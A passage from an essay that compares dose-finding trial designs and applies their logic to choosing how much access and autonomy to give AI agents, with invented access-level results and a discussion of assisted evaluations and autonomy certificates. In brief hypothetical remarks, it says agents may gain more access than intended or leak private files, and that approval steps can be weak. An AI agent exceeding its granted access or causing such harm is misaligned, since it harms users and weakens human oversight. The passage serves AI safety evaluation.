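| 3: 0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.70; 0.40 throughout | 1 | 4 | 51.5 / 53.8 | 2.4 / 0.8 |
| 5: 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60; 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, then 0.70 | 3 | 3 | 25.9 / 30.6 | 50.4 / 15.2 |
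| 6: 0.10, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60; 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, then 0.70 | 3 | 3 | 24.6 / 14.2 | 35.6 / 4.2 |
| 9: 0.25, 0.43, 0.50, 0.58, 0.64, 0.75; 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63 | 1, or stop | 1 | 40.0 / 39.8 | 41.2 / 9.8 |
| 13: 0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50; 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, then 0.55 | 5 | 5 | 50.3 / 37.5 | 9.7 / 4.2 |

Scenario 3 gives the clearest reason to measure efficacy. Every dose in it works equally well, so the best dose is the mildest, which is toxic to 1% of patients. A search for the highest safe dose would aim for dose 4, which is toxic to a quarter of patients and works no better.

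In scenario 9, only the lowest dose is tolerable. Both designs recommend it in about 40% of trials, but MTA-RA recommends the toxic second dose in 33.1% of trials and TS_A in 9.2%. TS_A avoids toxic doses mainly by stopping early, which it does in about half of trials, compared with 18.8% for MTA-RA.

TS_A does worse in scenario 13, where it finds the best dose in 37.5% of trials, compared with 50.3% for MTA-RA. In nearly a third of trials, TS_A picks dose 4, which works in 35% of patients, while the best dose works in 55%. Plain Thompson sampling, without the admissible set, finds the best dose in 39.0% of trials, so the extra safety rules explain little of the loss.

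Ten of the 13 scenarios have a single best dose by Aziz and colleagues' count. TS_A selects it more often than MTA-RA in eight of them, but does so much worse in scenarios 6 and 13 that both designs select it about 45% of the time on average. The case for TS_A therefore rests on safety, as it did when toxicity was the only outcome. TS_A gave a smaller share of patients doses above θ in every scenario. The reported shares appear to exclude trials that stopped early, which would exaggerate the gap when TS_A stops more often. In the completed trials of scenario 9, 37% of TS_A's patients and 61% of MTA-RA's received doses above θ.

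A trial that measures efficacy can also show that no dose is worth giving. In scenario 10, the three tolerable doses work in at most 5% of patients, and TS_A stops without a recommendation in 94.1% of trials. A search based on toxicity alone would have aimed for dose 3, which is safe but rarely works.

### Other designs with two outcomes

In *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) present an algorithm that tries to help as many trial patients as possible while keeping toxicity over the whole search within a limit with high probability. One version assumes that efficacy rises with dose and then levels off.

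Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, use separate Thompson samplers for efficacy and safety and combine the two draws into one score:

w × efficacy + (1 − w) × safety

The next patient is most likely to receive the dose with the best chance of scoring highest, given that patient's characteristics. The weight w lets investigators accept more risk for a cancer drug than for a skin treatment, but it does not cap the risk. Suppose w is 0.5 and safety is the share of patients without a toxicity. A dose that works in 90% of patients and harms 40% scores 0.75, higher than the 0.725 for a dose that works in 60% and harms 15%. An evaluator with a fixed limit on harm would have to add that limit separately.

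*Stochastically Constrained Best Arm Identification with Thompson Sampling* keeps a ceiling and looks for the most effective option beneath it. Plain Thompson sampling is inefficient here because it eventually spends nearly all its samples on the apparent best option and too few on ruling out the others. The paper's algorithm therefore tests the option that wins the draw only with a set probability β, and otherwise redraws until a different option wins. In the paper's dose-finding test, one version of the algorithm chose wrongly 18% of the time after 3,500 samples and 6% after 8,000, compared with 27% and 13% when samples were split equally among the options.

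Those sample sizes are realistic for AI tests, but the method assumes that one option is strictly better than all the others. When benefit levels off, several options tie for best, and the algorithm would keep sampling them to find a difference that does not exist.

### The least intensity that does the job

An AI intervention can also stop becoming more useful before it stops becoming more dangerous. Suppose an office agent has these invented results, and the limit on harm is 1%:

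| Level of access | Tasks completed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1: read the calendar | 40% | 0.1% |
| 2: also read email and files | 82% | 0.2% |
| 3: also send and edit | 84% | 0.8% |
| 4: administrator rights | 84% | 3% |

Level 3 is the highest level within the safety limit. For every 10,000 tasks, it results in 200 more completions and 60 more harmful outcomes than level 2. Many developers would find that a poor trade.

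Under Aziz and colleagues' definition, the answer would still be level 3, because 84% is more than 82%. In two of their own scenarios, where efficacy kept rising slowly, they used their judgement to count a lower dose as the right answer. An evaluator can settle this in advance by choosing a success rate that is good enough. If that rate is 80%, the answer is level 2.

A fixed success threshold also makes the search safer. The evaluator can start at the lowest level and stop at the first one that passes, without running levels 3 and 4. Finding where usefulness levels off requires running at least one level above that point.

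Measuring usefulness usually takes fewer runs than measuring rare harm. If an agent completes 90% of its tasks, about 85 independent runs give an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its success rate exceeds 80%. Showing that the rate of harm is below 0.001 takes 2,995 runs without any harm. An evaluator can therefore find the lowest level that is useful enough first, then spend most of the runs testing that level for harm. The harm test is still necessary because a lower level isn't always safer.

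### Assisted evaluations

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, also uses a success threshold, but applies it to levels of autonomy defined by the user's role. The user operates the agent directly at level 1, is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4, and only observes at level 5.

In an assisted evaluation, a person or another AI system can help the agent. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If its success rate is below a threshold T, the helper approves or rejects its actions, then gives advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. This identifies the least user involvement the agent needs. To save rounds, evaluators can start at the level where they expect the agent to pass.

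This procedure searches for the highest level of autonomy at which the agent still succeeds, whereas the least sufficient level is the lowest. The highest safe level depends on harm, which the assisted evaluation does not measure. An agent that finishes every task alone would be rated level 5 even if it leaked private files. A developer could instead record harmful outcomes in each round and choose the most user involvement that is still practical.

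### Why the highest safe level still matters

Users may go above the recommended setting. A customer with a hard task might give the office agent administrator rights, and a developer who tested only level 2 would not know whether that raises the harm rate to 0.3% or 30%. The agent can also end up with more access than anyone intended, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents.

Human approval may be a weak barrier between levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous, its risk is similar to that of an agent that needs none. They also worry that inattentive users will approve whatever the agent proposes. An evaluator should therefore test what happens when a user approves everything.

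In oncology, the limit on what patients could tolerate became the standard dose. FDA notes that companies often used the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) in their later trials, or the highest dose tested if they had not found an MTD. If the highest safe level of an AI intervention is published, developers could make the same mistake by treating it as the default.

They can avoid it by reporting two levels and enforcing the upper one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose certificates in which an outside body states the maximum autonomy an agent may have. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. A similar certificate for tool access could set level 2 as the office agent's default and level 3 as its maximum, with the software refusing any request for administrator rights.
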